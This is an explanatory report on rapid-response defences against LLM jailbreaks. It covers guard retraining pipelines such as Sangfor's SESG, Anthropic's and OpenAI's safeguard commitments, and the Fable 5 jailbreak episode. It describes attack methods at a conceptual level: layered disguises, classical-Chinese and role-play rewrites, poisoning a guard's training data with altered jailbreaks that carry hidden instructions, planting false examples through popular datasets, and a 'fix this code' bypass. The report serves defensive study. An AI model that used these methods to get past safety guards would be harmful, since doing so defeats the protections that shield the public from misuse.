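If the chance of detecting a successful jailbreak (q) is 90%, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding once unnoticed and a 1% chance of succeeding twice without either being noticed. GuardrailAgent's output agent detected only 15.9% of the jailbreaks that had passed the input agent. At that rate, four successes would have a 50% chance of all going unnoticed. These calculations assume that detections are independent, which is unlikely because a disguise that gets past the judge once will probably do so again. Using a different model as the judge might help, but Le and colleagues did not test this.

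### Combined strategies

Attackers can also combine several known strategies in one message. Hu and Hooi report that their defence remained robust against an attack that layered several disguises to avoid triggering the rules. GuardrailAgent detected 99.4% of attacks that combined encoding with another known technique, compared with 98.1% of attacks that used encoding alone. However, its knowledge bases already covered both techniques, and the combination was fixed in advance.

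An attack that combines strategies could be harder to stop if the defence recognises each strategy only in its usual form. SED selects at most two policies per group, which makes the agent more likely to receive rules about different parts of a combined attack. But three policies may not be enough for an attack with many layers, and the combined text might not closely resemble any one policy. The general rules higher in the tree are meant to help in such cases, but Le and colleagues did not test them separately against combined attacks, so their value here remains a conjecture.

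### False examples in the update process

Rapid response gives attackers a new way to interfere with the defence, because the developer trains it on material that attackers wrote. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this in the laboratory with an attacker who could alter a few of the jailbreaks that the developer observes, but not the harmless examples or the labels. The altered jailbreaks still worked, so they passed the developer's check. They also contained hidden instructions that changed what the proliferation model wrote, and the resulting variants distorted the guard's training.

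When about 1% of the training data was altered, some guards blocked every harmless message in a format that the attacker had chosen. Others missed up to 96% of harmful messages that contained a particular signal, even if the attacks used strategies from the guard's training set. The researchers did not attack a live service, where the developer might discard the altered examples or notice the damage before deployment.

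Proliferation makes each false example more influential. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, an attacker needed to control 18 of the 900 observed jailbreaks to affect 1% of the training set. With one example per strategy, as in the hardest test by Peng and colleagues, a single altered jailbreak could affect as many as 1,000 of the 12,000 training examples, or about 8%. This figure is an extrapolation from the two designs, but it suggests that learning from very few examples carries an extra risk.

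The system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* confirms that a reported problem is real before starting an update. This should prevent made-up reports from triggering updates, but it would not be enough against Huang and colleagues' attack, because the observed jailbreaks in that attack were real. The developer would also need to inspect the generated variants.

Tests of the updated guard need to cover many subjects and formats separately. If legal questions make up 1% of traffic and the guard starts blocking 98% of them but nothing else, the overall benign refusal rate rises by only about one percentage point. A hidden signal is harder to find because the guard may still catch the same attacks without it.

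It is not known how well defences that store written rules would resist poisoning. Le and colleagues report no poisoning test for SED, but they acknowledge that a memory which accepts new entries without restriction gives attackers a lasting way in. SED's synthesiser reads text from successful attacks, so hidden instructions might influence the policies it writes. However, a developer can read and delete a bad policy, unlike a change to a guard's weights. The HarmBench library had only 12 policies, few enough for one person to check.

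Hu and Hooi's system keeps at most four rules for each attack method and discards duplicates, which limits how many rules an attacker could add by repeating similar examples. It also never writes a rule from a request its classifier has labelled benign. This protects harmless users from mistaken rules, but a jailbreak mislabelled as benign could succeed repeatedly without the system learning from it.

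False examples can also enter by accident. GuardrailAgent collected prompts from a public set of jailbreaks that included ordinary role-play requests, such as those for a coding mentor and a travel itinerary. It then wrongly flagged requests for a debugging exercise and a day's sightseeing in Rome because they resembled those entries. In all, it flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. The system chooses datasets partly by their downloads and likes, so an attacker might try to plant false examples by publishing a dataset and making it look popular. Its developers did not test this.

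## How quickly has a guardrail in commercial use been updated?

Updating a guardrail in a running service involves delays that laboratory tests don't measure, because staff have to confirm the problem and approve the release. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, took 16 to 24 hours to train its commercial guard against each new threat using a system called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did most of the work by hand. Two of the paper's authors work for Sangfor and the lead author was an intern there, so the figures come partly from people with an interest in the product.

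The guard is a version of the open model Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. Sangfor deployed the first version, v0, on 30 March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 Chinese and English examples. By June, 15 new threats had required an update. The paper covers six of them, which led to versions v1 to v6.

### What starts an update

SESG responds to new attack forms and to new harmful topics. A new attack form disguises a familiar harm, for example by writing a request for explosives in classical Chinese. With a new harmful topic, even a plainly worded request gets through, such as a question about betting systems when nobody has trained the guard to treat gambling advice as harmful.

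Sangfor's blue team, the staff who defend the product, learns of new attack forms from customers, internal red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. The developers consider automatic detection of these forms unreliable because they vary so much. The team learns of new topics mainly from customers. For example, a bank might notice that the guard is letting through requests for help with gambling.

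To find topics that no customer has reported, SESG looks for messages whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. SESG computes an embedding φ(x) of each message x and finds the ten training examples x′ with the most similar embeddings. The novelty score is their average distance from x:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))).

The score is one minus the average of the ten cosine similarities, so an average of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. To set the threshold, SESG scores each training example against the rest and takes the 99th percentile of those scores. Even if live traffic exactly resembled the training data, about 1% of messages, or 10,000 in every million, would therefore exceed the threshold. SESG groups these messages and passes only groups of at least 30 to the blue team, which decides whether each group represents a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about,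 or noise.

However a threat is found, an update begins only after the blue team confirms it. The team supplies at least 30 examples, compared with one per strategy in Peng and colleagues' hardest test. It also describes what separates harmful messages from harmless ones. For gambling, a message counts as harmful if it helps or encourages someone to gamble, but not merely for mentioning betting.

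### Why the harmless examples must resemble the attacks

SESG then generates about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, usually split evenly between Chinese and English. It uses three language models to write them, partly because a single model would refuse too many of the tasks.

For a new attack form, a model derives rewriting rules from the observed examples. SESG applies these rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones, and each rewritten request keeps its original label. The rules change only the form, so the new data can cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories even if the observed attacks covered only one. For classical Chinese, SESG discards any rewritten request that could be read as a discussion of history or literature, because it may have lost its harmful meaning.

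Without the harmless half, the guard could learn to block classical Chinese itself, just as a guard trained on cipher attacks could learn to block all encoded text. Research on prompt injection has documented the same problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains that models learn to react to phrases such as "ignore instructions" instead of the threat, because these phrases are common in the attacks used for training but rare in the harmless examples. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) attributes such shortcuts especially to a lack of harmless examples that resemble attacks.

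Removing a shortcut that a guard has learned can make the guard worse at detecting attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024), which presents a guard against prompt injection, tested an existing method for removing shortcuts. The guard blocked fewer harmless prompts, but its score on malicious prompts fell by about 10%. The paper's own training method avoided this loss.

SESG chooses harmless examples according to the kind of threat. For a new attack form, most are ordinary safe requests rewritten in that form, while 20% to 30% closely resemble harmful ones. For a new topic, all of them closely resemble harmful ones. One topic was false safety advice, where a harmful example was advice to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. Its harmless counterpart was advice to open the windows and leave. The two share a topic and tone, so a guard can only separate them by learning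 which advice is dangerous.

### Checking the labels and rebalancing the data

A language model checks each label against the blue team's description before training. A general question such as "is this harmful?" tends to get the same answer for a betting guide and a warning against gambling, because they share so many words. SESG therefore writes two sets of instructions for each threat, one for finding harmless messages among the examples labelled harmful and one for finding disguised harm among those labelled harmless. It sends faulty examples back for rewriting.

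It then selects the examples that the deployed guard finds difficult. The guard classifies each one eight times, with some randomness in its answers. An example counts as hard if the guard makes any mistake or if its average confidence is 80% or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds a limited number of easy ones with each label:

easy examples kept = ρ × number of hard examples with that label,

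or all the easy ones, if there are fewer. The fraction ρ is 0.5 for the label the guard handles better and 0.25 for the other.

In the gambling update, the deployed guard mostly erred by missing harmful messages. The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. The rule adds 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a training set of 2,740. These additions reduce the ratio of harmful to harmless examples from about 2.7 to 2.3 and also train the guard on the kinds of messages it already handles well.

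The researchers used two threats to test other ways of choosing the data. The results below show the guard's recall and false positive rate (FPR).

| Data used | Gambling: examples | Recall | FPR | Role-play: examples | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update (v0) | – | 42.6% | 17.8% | – | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% |
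| SESG's fractions reversed | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| SESG's method | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Leaving out the easy examples clearly hurt. The case for rebalancing is weaker, because the whole batch did about as well as SESG's selection on role-play and only slightly worse on gambling. The main benefit is a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round. (The paper puts the loss from using only hard examples at eight to nine F1 points. For role-play, the recall and false positive rate in its own table imply a loss of about five points.)

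The role-play results also show that a guard can need an update because it blocks too much. On that test set, v0 already caught 1,227 of 1,260 harmful messages, and the retrained guard caught only four more. But v0 wrongly flagged 430 of the 643 harmless messages, while the retrained guard wrongly flagged 11.

### Training and release

Each round retrains all the parameters of the original Qwen3 model on the base data and the examples kept from every round so far. AdaptiveGuard instead adds a small LoRA adapter to the existing guard. Retraining from the original model takes more computing, but it keeps earlier threats in the training data, and a failed round does not affect the next version.

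SESG decides what to do with the retrained guard from its F1 score.

- If the score on the new threat is below 90%, SESG generates new data and tries again.
- If it is at least 95%, and the score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points, the guard is ready for release.
- In all other cases, SESG corrects the guard by reinforcement learning. The guard gives eight answers to each example and learns from a reward for correct labels, with a larger penalty for missing harm than for blocking a harmless message.

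After a second failure, SESG sends the threat to the blue team. Two of the six updates needed the correction stage. That stage raised the score on classical Chinese from 92.7% to 96.7%, and on role-play from 93.5% to 98.4%. In the role-play round, it also improved the scores on all earlier threats. But the score on requests disguised as mathematics, which the guard had not yet trained on, fell from 73.2% to 68.7%.

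### When the clock starts

A round without the correction stage takes about 16 hours:

2 hours (confirmation and evidence) + 5 (generation) + 3 (checking and rebalancing) + 6 (training) = 16.

The correction adds about eight hours. Only the first two hours need human work, and training uses eight Nvidia H100 processors. If SESG had to repeat generation, checking and training, that would add about 14 hours.

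The 16 to 24 hours start when the blue team begins to confirm the threat. They exclude the time between an attacker's first success and when the blue team learns of it, as well as any wait for a group of similar messages to reach 30. The published breakdown also has no entry for the release review, although the paper lists this review among the things that now determine how quickly updates are made. The exposure window is therefore longer than this, by an unknown amount.

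The paper says that SESG takes roughly a fifth of the time of the manual process, in which staff label data, train the guard, inspect its mistakes and repeat. The published ranges are 16 to 24 hours for SESG and 40 to 90 hours for the manual process, so the speed-up could be anywhere from less than twofold to nearly sixfold. Sangfor also closed 14 threats in two months with SESG, or seven a month, compared with the three or four a month that the blue team closed before.

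The paper describes SESG's 14 successes as "autonomous", but people still confirmed all 15 threats, so the word means that nobody had to take over after confirmation. The fifteenth threat was an attack in a language with little available training data. SESG failed twice and passed it to the blue team. The developers say this happened because the models that generate the examples are weak in such languages. The paper does not give the blue team's time, so the timings leave out the slowest case.

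SESG also handles only single requests or exchanges, because nearly all of Sangfor's customer traffic takes that form. The timings don't apply to attacks that develop over a long conversation.

### Results on the six threats

The timings and the count of 14 come from Sangfor's live operation. The accuracy figures come from test sets, six of which the researchers drew mainly from customer traffic, with some harmless messages written by the blue team. The tests excluded the examples used to start each update. The table gives F1 scores for the starting guard, the best of eight static guards with up to 9 billion parameters, AdaptiveGuard, and the final version of Sangfor's guard.

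| Threat | v0 | Best static guard | AdaptiveGuard | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | 93.4% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| False claims about territory | 21.6% | 27.1% | 18.8% | 99.1% |
| False safety advice | 61.0% | 88.8% | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Gambling | 52.4% | 84.2% | 86.4% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical disguise | 58.0% | 78.4% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

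Sangfor's guard had trained on these threats and the static guards had not, so the comparison shows the value of updating more than the quality of the guard. The largest gap, on territorial claims, also reflects a difference in policy. Sangfor's harm categories follow the content rules of the country where the guard operates, and one example classed as harmful is a joke about hot pot that treats Chongqing as part of South Korea. Developers elsewhere may not have intended their guards to block the joke.

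AdaptiveGuard's results show that novelty detection can fail to trigger an update. False claims about territory and false safety advice look like ordinary text, so its detector never flagged them and AdaptiveGuard never trained on them. It flagged 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four threats. The researchers gave it SESG's whole batch for those four, but its final scores were still lower than SESG's.

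SESG's reported scores may be slightly too high because it appears to have used the same tests to decide whether to correct or release a guard. Each version then had to score at least 95% on its own threat. Based on their later work on *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers similarly warned that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them and still need regular human red-teaming.

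Three more test sets give a partial check. They contain attacks made with published methods for classical Chinese, role-play and symbolic logic, and no harmless messages. With no harmless messages, precision is always 100%, so

recall = F1 / (2 − F1).

The final F1 scores of 94.0%, 97.1% and 92.4% therefore mean that the guard caught about 89%, 94% and 86% of the attacks. These are good results on data from outside Sangfor's traffic, though 14% of the logic attacks got past the guard. On classical Chinese, it led the next best guard, AdaptiveGuard, by about ten points. On the logic attacks, it was only one point ahead of Qwen3Guard, which had no such training and scored 91.4%. AdaptiveGuard did better than Sangfor's guard on the role-play attacks.

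Updates helped Sangfor's guard much less with threats it had not yet trained on. After three rounds of updates on other threats, its score on gambling had risen only from 52.4% to 60.0%. An update on gambling then raised it to 98.6%. The guard therefore needs a separate update for most new threats.

### False positives and earlier skills

The guard's score on each of the six threats never fell more than about 1.4 points below its level just after the update for that threat. On six public tests of general safety screening, v6 scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than v0. The researchers repeated all six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and each finished above 95% on every threat.

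XSTest, one of the public tests, checks whether a system refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Sangfor's guard improved its score from 79.7% to 82.7%, but the best static guard scored 92.6%. The updates reduced overblocking for the forms and topics they covered, but the guard may still be too strict on others.

The paper does not give the share of harmless live messages that the guard blocks. The test results are a poor substitute because some of the harmless test messages were ones the guard had wrongly flagged in use, which makes the set harder than ordinary traffic. The choice of test messages can greatly change a false positive rate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guard that blocked 76% to 81% of harmless messages chosen to be difficult. It contrasts this with a study that reported 0.0% to 0.4% after removing harmless images that the guard did not already classify as safe.

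A company can measure overblocking on live traffic by running a guard without letting it block anything. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Persona Guardrail* how Uber does this with a guard for its customer-facing assistants. The guard works from written lists of what an assistant should and should not handle. During the trial, developers look for legitimate requests that the lists don't cover and add them. Pal and colleagues report very low rates of wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed messages in production. Sangfor could test each new version this way before release, though the trial would lengthen the exposure window.

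## How do the developers of frontier models use rapid response?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 although it could not rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Rapid response was part of the company's case that the release was safe. The method faced much more public pressure in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Developers have made many commitments about jailbreaks but have published far fewer measurements of how well their responses work.

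### What Anthropic's policy required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections a model needs before release. In the version that applied in May 2025, the ASL-3 standard required "rapid remediation". Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep the system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm. The policy set no deadline. Its examples of suitable techniques were patching quickly, reporting to law enforcement, and storing any logs needed for these.

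The safeguards report that Anthropic published that month describes two tiers of response. In the first, the company adjusts its guards without major changes to the rest of the system, which it says it can often do in 1 to 10 days. The second is for attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness. It may involve new defence techniques or a new architecture, and takes weeks to months. The choice depends on

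- whether the jailbreak is publicly known
- how many questions it works on and how good the answers are
- what resources each possible fix needs
- how the fix would affect legitimate users.

These times are estimates rather than guarantees. Anthropic's companion report on activating ASL-3 says only that the company aims to reinforce its guards "within days to weeks". The safeguards report also lists stronger measures that Anthropic could take, but does not commit to taking, if jailbreaks became too common or too hard to fix. These include larger guards, classifiers that read the model's internal values, and regex filters. Anthropic does commit to investigating and taking corrective action within 30 days if it learns of a change that could materially weaken its safety case.

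An update also has to reach every service that offers the model. Anthropic sells access to Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, and says rapid response covers all of them, with some technical differences. Retraining a guard has no effect on the vetted customers whom Anthropic exempts from it. The company relies on continued monitoring of these customers, and reserves the right to switch the guards back on if it suspects misuse.

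Based on its plans and test results, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 37 to 73 days a year. Anthropic made the forecast as it released the model, so it relied on red-teaming and experiments rather than a record of attacks against the deployed system.

### Anthropic's test of rapid response

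The safeguards report describes one experiment on rapid response, which used about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers split the prompts by time into an earlier and a later half. They used jailbreak proliferation to generate variants of the earlier attacks and trained a guard on those variants. On the later half, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%.

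Splitting the prompts by time makes the test more realistic. Attackers often try many slight variations of one prompt, and a random split would put near-copies in both halves. Here the guard learned only from attacks a defender could have seen by the halfway point. The attacks also came from people searching for weaknesses in a guarded model, whereas Peng and colleagues used six published strategies and chose the variants themselves.

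In other respects the test was easier than live use. The defender had thousands of prompts to learn from, so we can't infer much from the result about a jailbreak that someone has used only once. Some testers probably contributed to both halves and may have kept using the same ideas. All of them were also attacking an older guard, so they couldn't see which attacks the retrained one blocked and try others instead.

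The retrained guard blocked more harmless biology questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with its false positive rate rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Peng and colleagues reset their guard's cut-off to keep the benign refusal rate steady, but Anthropic does not say whether it did the same. Part of the fall in ASR may therefore have come from the guard becoming stricter rather than more accurate. Anthropic suggests adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data, much as Sangfor adds harmless messages that resemble attacks.

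Creating the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one to two hours. Deploying it could sometimes take days. If those times are typical, training takes up very little of the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic allows for a response.

Anthropic also expects repeated fixes to make its guards more robust in general, because it found that training against one category of jailbreak can help against new categories. This claim concerns new ways to disguise a topic that the guard already covers. Sangfor's guard improved little on gambling after updates on other threats, but gambling was a new topic.

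### Why guards suit rapid response

A developer could respond to a jailbreak by retraining the main model, but this might change the model's behaviour on any task, so the developer would have to test all of it again. Retraining a separate guard can change which messages get through, but not how the model answers them. The developer can also replace the guard without waiting for the next version of the model.

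Guards also make jailbreaks harder to find. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, the four people who obtained answers to all eight chemical weapons questions each needed at least 33 hours, by Anthropic's estimate. A technique that worked on some questions did not necessarily work on the rest. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the system that graded their answers. After obtaining seven answers, they needed at least three more hours of active effort for the eighth.

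Someone trying to build a weapon would have to judge the chemistry themselves, without that grader. Each failed attempt also gives the developer's monitors another chance to detect the attacker. If the developer then blocks the technique, the attacker has to spend much of that time again.

In an earlier study for *Constitutional Classifiers*, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a guarded model. None found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

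Both studies used earlier guards than those Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4. The deployed guards are smaller and target a lower false-positive rate, and Anthropic warns that they may be less robust as a result. Screening every message adds computing to every answer, so developers have a reason to keep guards small. Anthropic describes the extra computing only as "moderate".

Before release, Anthropic compared the new guards with the version that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The test used attacks from a bug bounty on an early system, limited to those that had extracted at least half the details an unguarded model would give. The older version blocked 93.1% of them and the new one blocked 98.3%. The new guards also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. These attacks were not adapted to the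 guards, so the results do not cover attackers who adapt.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers three models, the most capable of which is Sol. OpenAI treats all three as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, and says it designed each model's safeguards to reduce these risks sufficiently.

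Before the launch, testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of the system card. The jailbreaks kept working during long tasks in which the model used tools, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing programs that exploit them. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported.

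These findings are more worrying in one respect than those from Anthropic's chemical weapons challenge, where jailbroken answers usually lacked details that an unguarded model would have given. The jailbreaks of Sol appeared not to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks, so an attacker would lose little capability by using one.

AISI reported the attacks to OpenAI before the model's public release, which gave OpenAI a chance to respond first. But a fix for one attack may not block its whole family, and AISI's success in every round suggests that skilled testers could find more jailbreaks after OpenAI had fixed the reported ones. According to The Decoder, AISI had also found a universal jailbreak of the earlier GPT-5.5 that worked on malicious cyber requests.

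Rapid response is also of limited use if a system answers dangerous requests that nobody has disguised. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts in a set of biology questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90%. A guard that misses a third of such requests needs better coverage of the subject, which variants of a known jailbreak would not necessarily provide. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between this test and the release.

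### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic considered it better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

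That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, because he was concerned that both models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred it from giving foreign nationals access to either model, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

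Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a licence for foreign access and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but gave no reason for the restrictions.

Accounts of the preceding hours conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials described the controls as a last resort. They said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company was suddenly given 90 minutes to remove the model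 and had not been warned of a national security threat beforehand.

### The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi summarizes the supposed jailbreak as "fix this code".

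A guard has trouble with such a request because programmers make it every day, and a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. A cipher attack has an unusual form that the guard can detect, but here the same words could come from the owner of the code or from someone who stole it.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, it found that less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5.

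Officials disagreed, maintaining that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to a later Fortune (2026) article. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. The government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique. Financial Express notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

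Officials also criticized Anthropic's conduct. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

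The government had reason to worry about Fable 5's safeguards, since only they separated the public model from one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. A jailbreak that removed them across many tasks would have given anyone access to the restricted model, but the public evidence concerned a much narrower bypass. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence about the severity of that bypass, although the company ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result.

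Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to apply. In its statement of 12 June, it wrote that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that all safeguards in the industry are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. Thousands of hours of testing before the launch, including by the US government and AISI, had not produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic's strategy was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. It argued that developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall.

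This argument is a valid objection to a rule that no jailbreak may succeed. It doesn't settle whether Fable 5 was safe enough to release, because two models can both be vulnerable to jailbreaks but differ greatly in how much harm a jailbreak allows.

### The update and the return

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new guard against the reported technique. The guard blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the test or a success rate for altered versions of the technique. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the update, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

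The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic over two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, starting with its own services. Customers on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms had to wait longer.

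Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days, but retraining a guard need not take that long, since the period also included negotiations, a review of Amazon's report and government testing. The public could have used the jailbreak for little more than three days, because the model was withdrawn before an update was ready. Withdrawing a model immediately stops every jailbreak of it, known or unknown, but also cuts off all legitimate users, who in this case included security teams that used Mythos 5 for defence.

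When the model returned, Anthropic made new commitments to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but set no deadline for completing them. It is also drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

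The episode affected other developers too. Gold reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default.

### The effect on security work

Anthropic deliberately sets its guards to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose a guard scores each message from 0 to 1, and an attacker's disguise lowers a dangerous request's score from 0.6 to 0.4. The request would pass a guard that blocks everything above 0.5, but not one that blocks everything above 0.3. The stricter guard would also block harmless requests that score between 0.3 and 0.5. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

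After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of the cyber tasks that the guards should block or allow.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
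| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

By these categories, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was low-risk, because other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because exploit development is on the list of tasks to block, but in this case even Anthropic's small model could do it. An output that counts as serious when no other tool can produce it can therefore become minor once many tools can.

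The list rules out much ordinary security work. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, use many of the same methods as criminals. A guard that processes only the conversation often cannot determine whether the system's owner has agreed to a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who does the work and with what authority, so it wants better access controls before it allows these tasks.

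Anthropic says that its new guard, updated against the Amazon technique, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which it intends to allow. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests the new guard blocks, so it is impossible to weigh the update's benefit against the disruption to programmers.

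Broad blocking may also encourage people to look for jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic argued that few people would have reason to, because its guards covered only a small number of uses and legitimate users could apply for exemptions. Fable 5's guards affect far more people, including security staff who might seek a way around them to do their jobs.

### Retraining a guard to block less

The same process can correct a guard that is too strict. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months while it developed a more precise guard.

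On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a replacement guard in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had rewritten the guard's constitution, the rules that separate permitted from prohibited content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Internal and external experts commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the guard.

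In Anthropic's tests, the new guard sent about 85% fewer biology requests than the old one to a less capable model. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should notice the greatest difference. Anthropic checked that the new guard still generally blocks harmful requests and research that could serve harmful purposes. However, it has not given an attack success rate for the new version, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the guard has become easier to jailbreak.

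Developers can discover overblocking more easily than successful jailbreaks, because legitimate users complain when a system refuses their questions, while attackers who get answers have good reason to keep quiet. A developer that starts with a very strict guard can therefore rely on users to report many of its mistakes. Anthropic's new guard still blocked professional biologists' work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the company plans to verify these users' identity and purpose instead of relying on a guard to infer them from the text.

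## When is a response fast enough to prevent harm?

A response prevents harm if it takes effect before an attacker has obtained enough to act on. If the attacker needs only one answer, an update made after the first success is too late to stop them, though it can still stop other people from using the same jailbreak. An update that takes several days may still stop an attacker who needs weeks of help before most of their work is done.

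### Counting successes during the exposure window

The exposure window, W, has three parts:

W = time to detect the jailbreak + time to build and test an update + time to deploy it.

If the jailbreak succeeds λ times a day, then

successes before the fix = λW

successes in the H days after the fix = λsH,

where s is the share of attacks that still succeed, relative to the number before the fix.

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 40 times a day, and the developer needs three days to detect it and one more to build, test and deploy an update. Attackers succeed 4 × 40 = 160 times before the fix. If the fix removes 93.6% of successes, as Guard Fine-tuning did for unseen variants in the first benchmark, about 40 × 0.064 × 30 ≈ 77 more follow over the next 30 days. The total over the 34 days is 237, compared with 1,360 without a fix. Because of the delay, a fix that removes 93.6% of successes prevents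 only 83% of them over the whole period.

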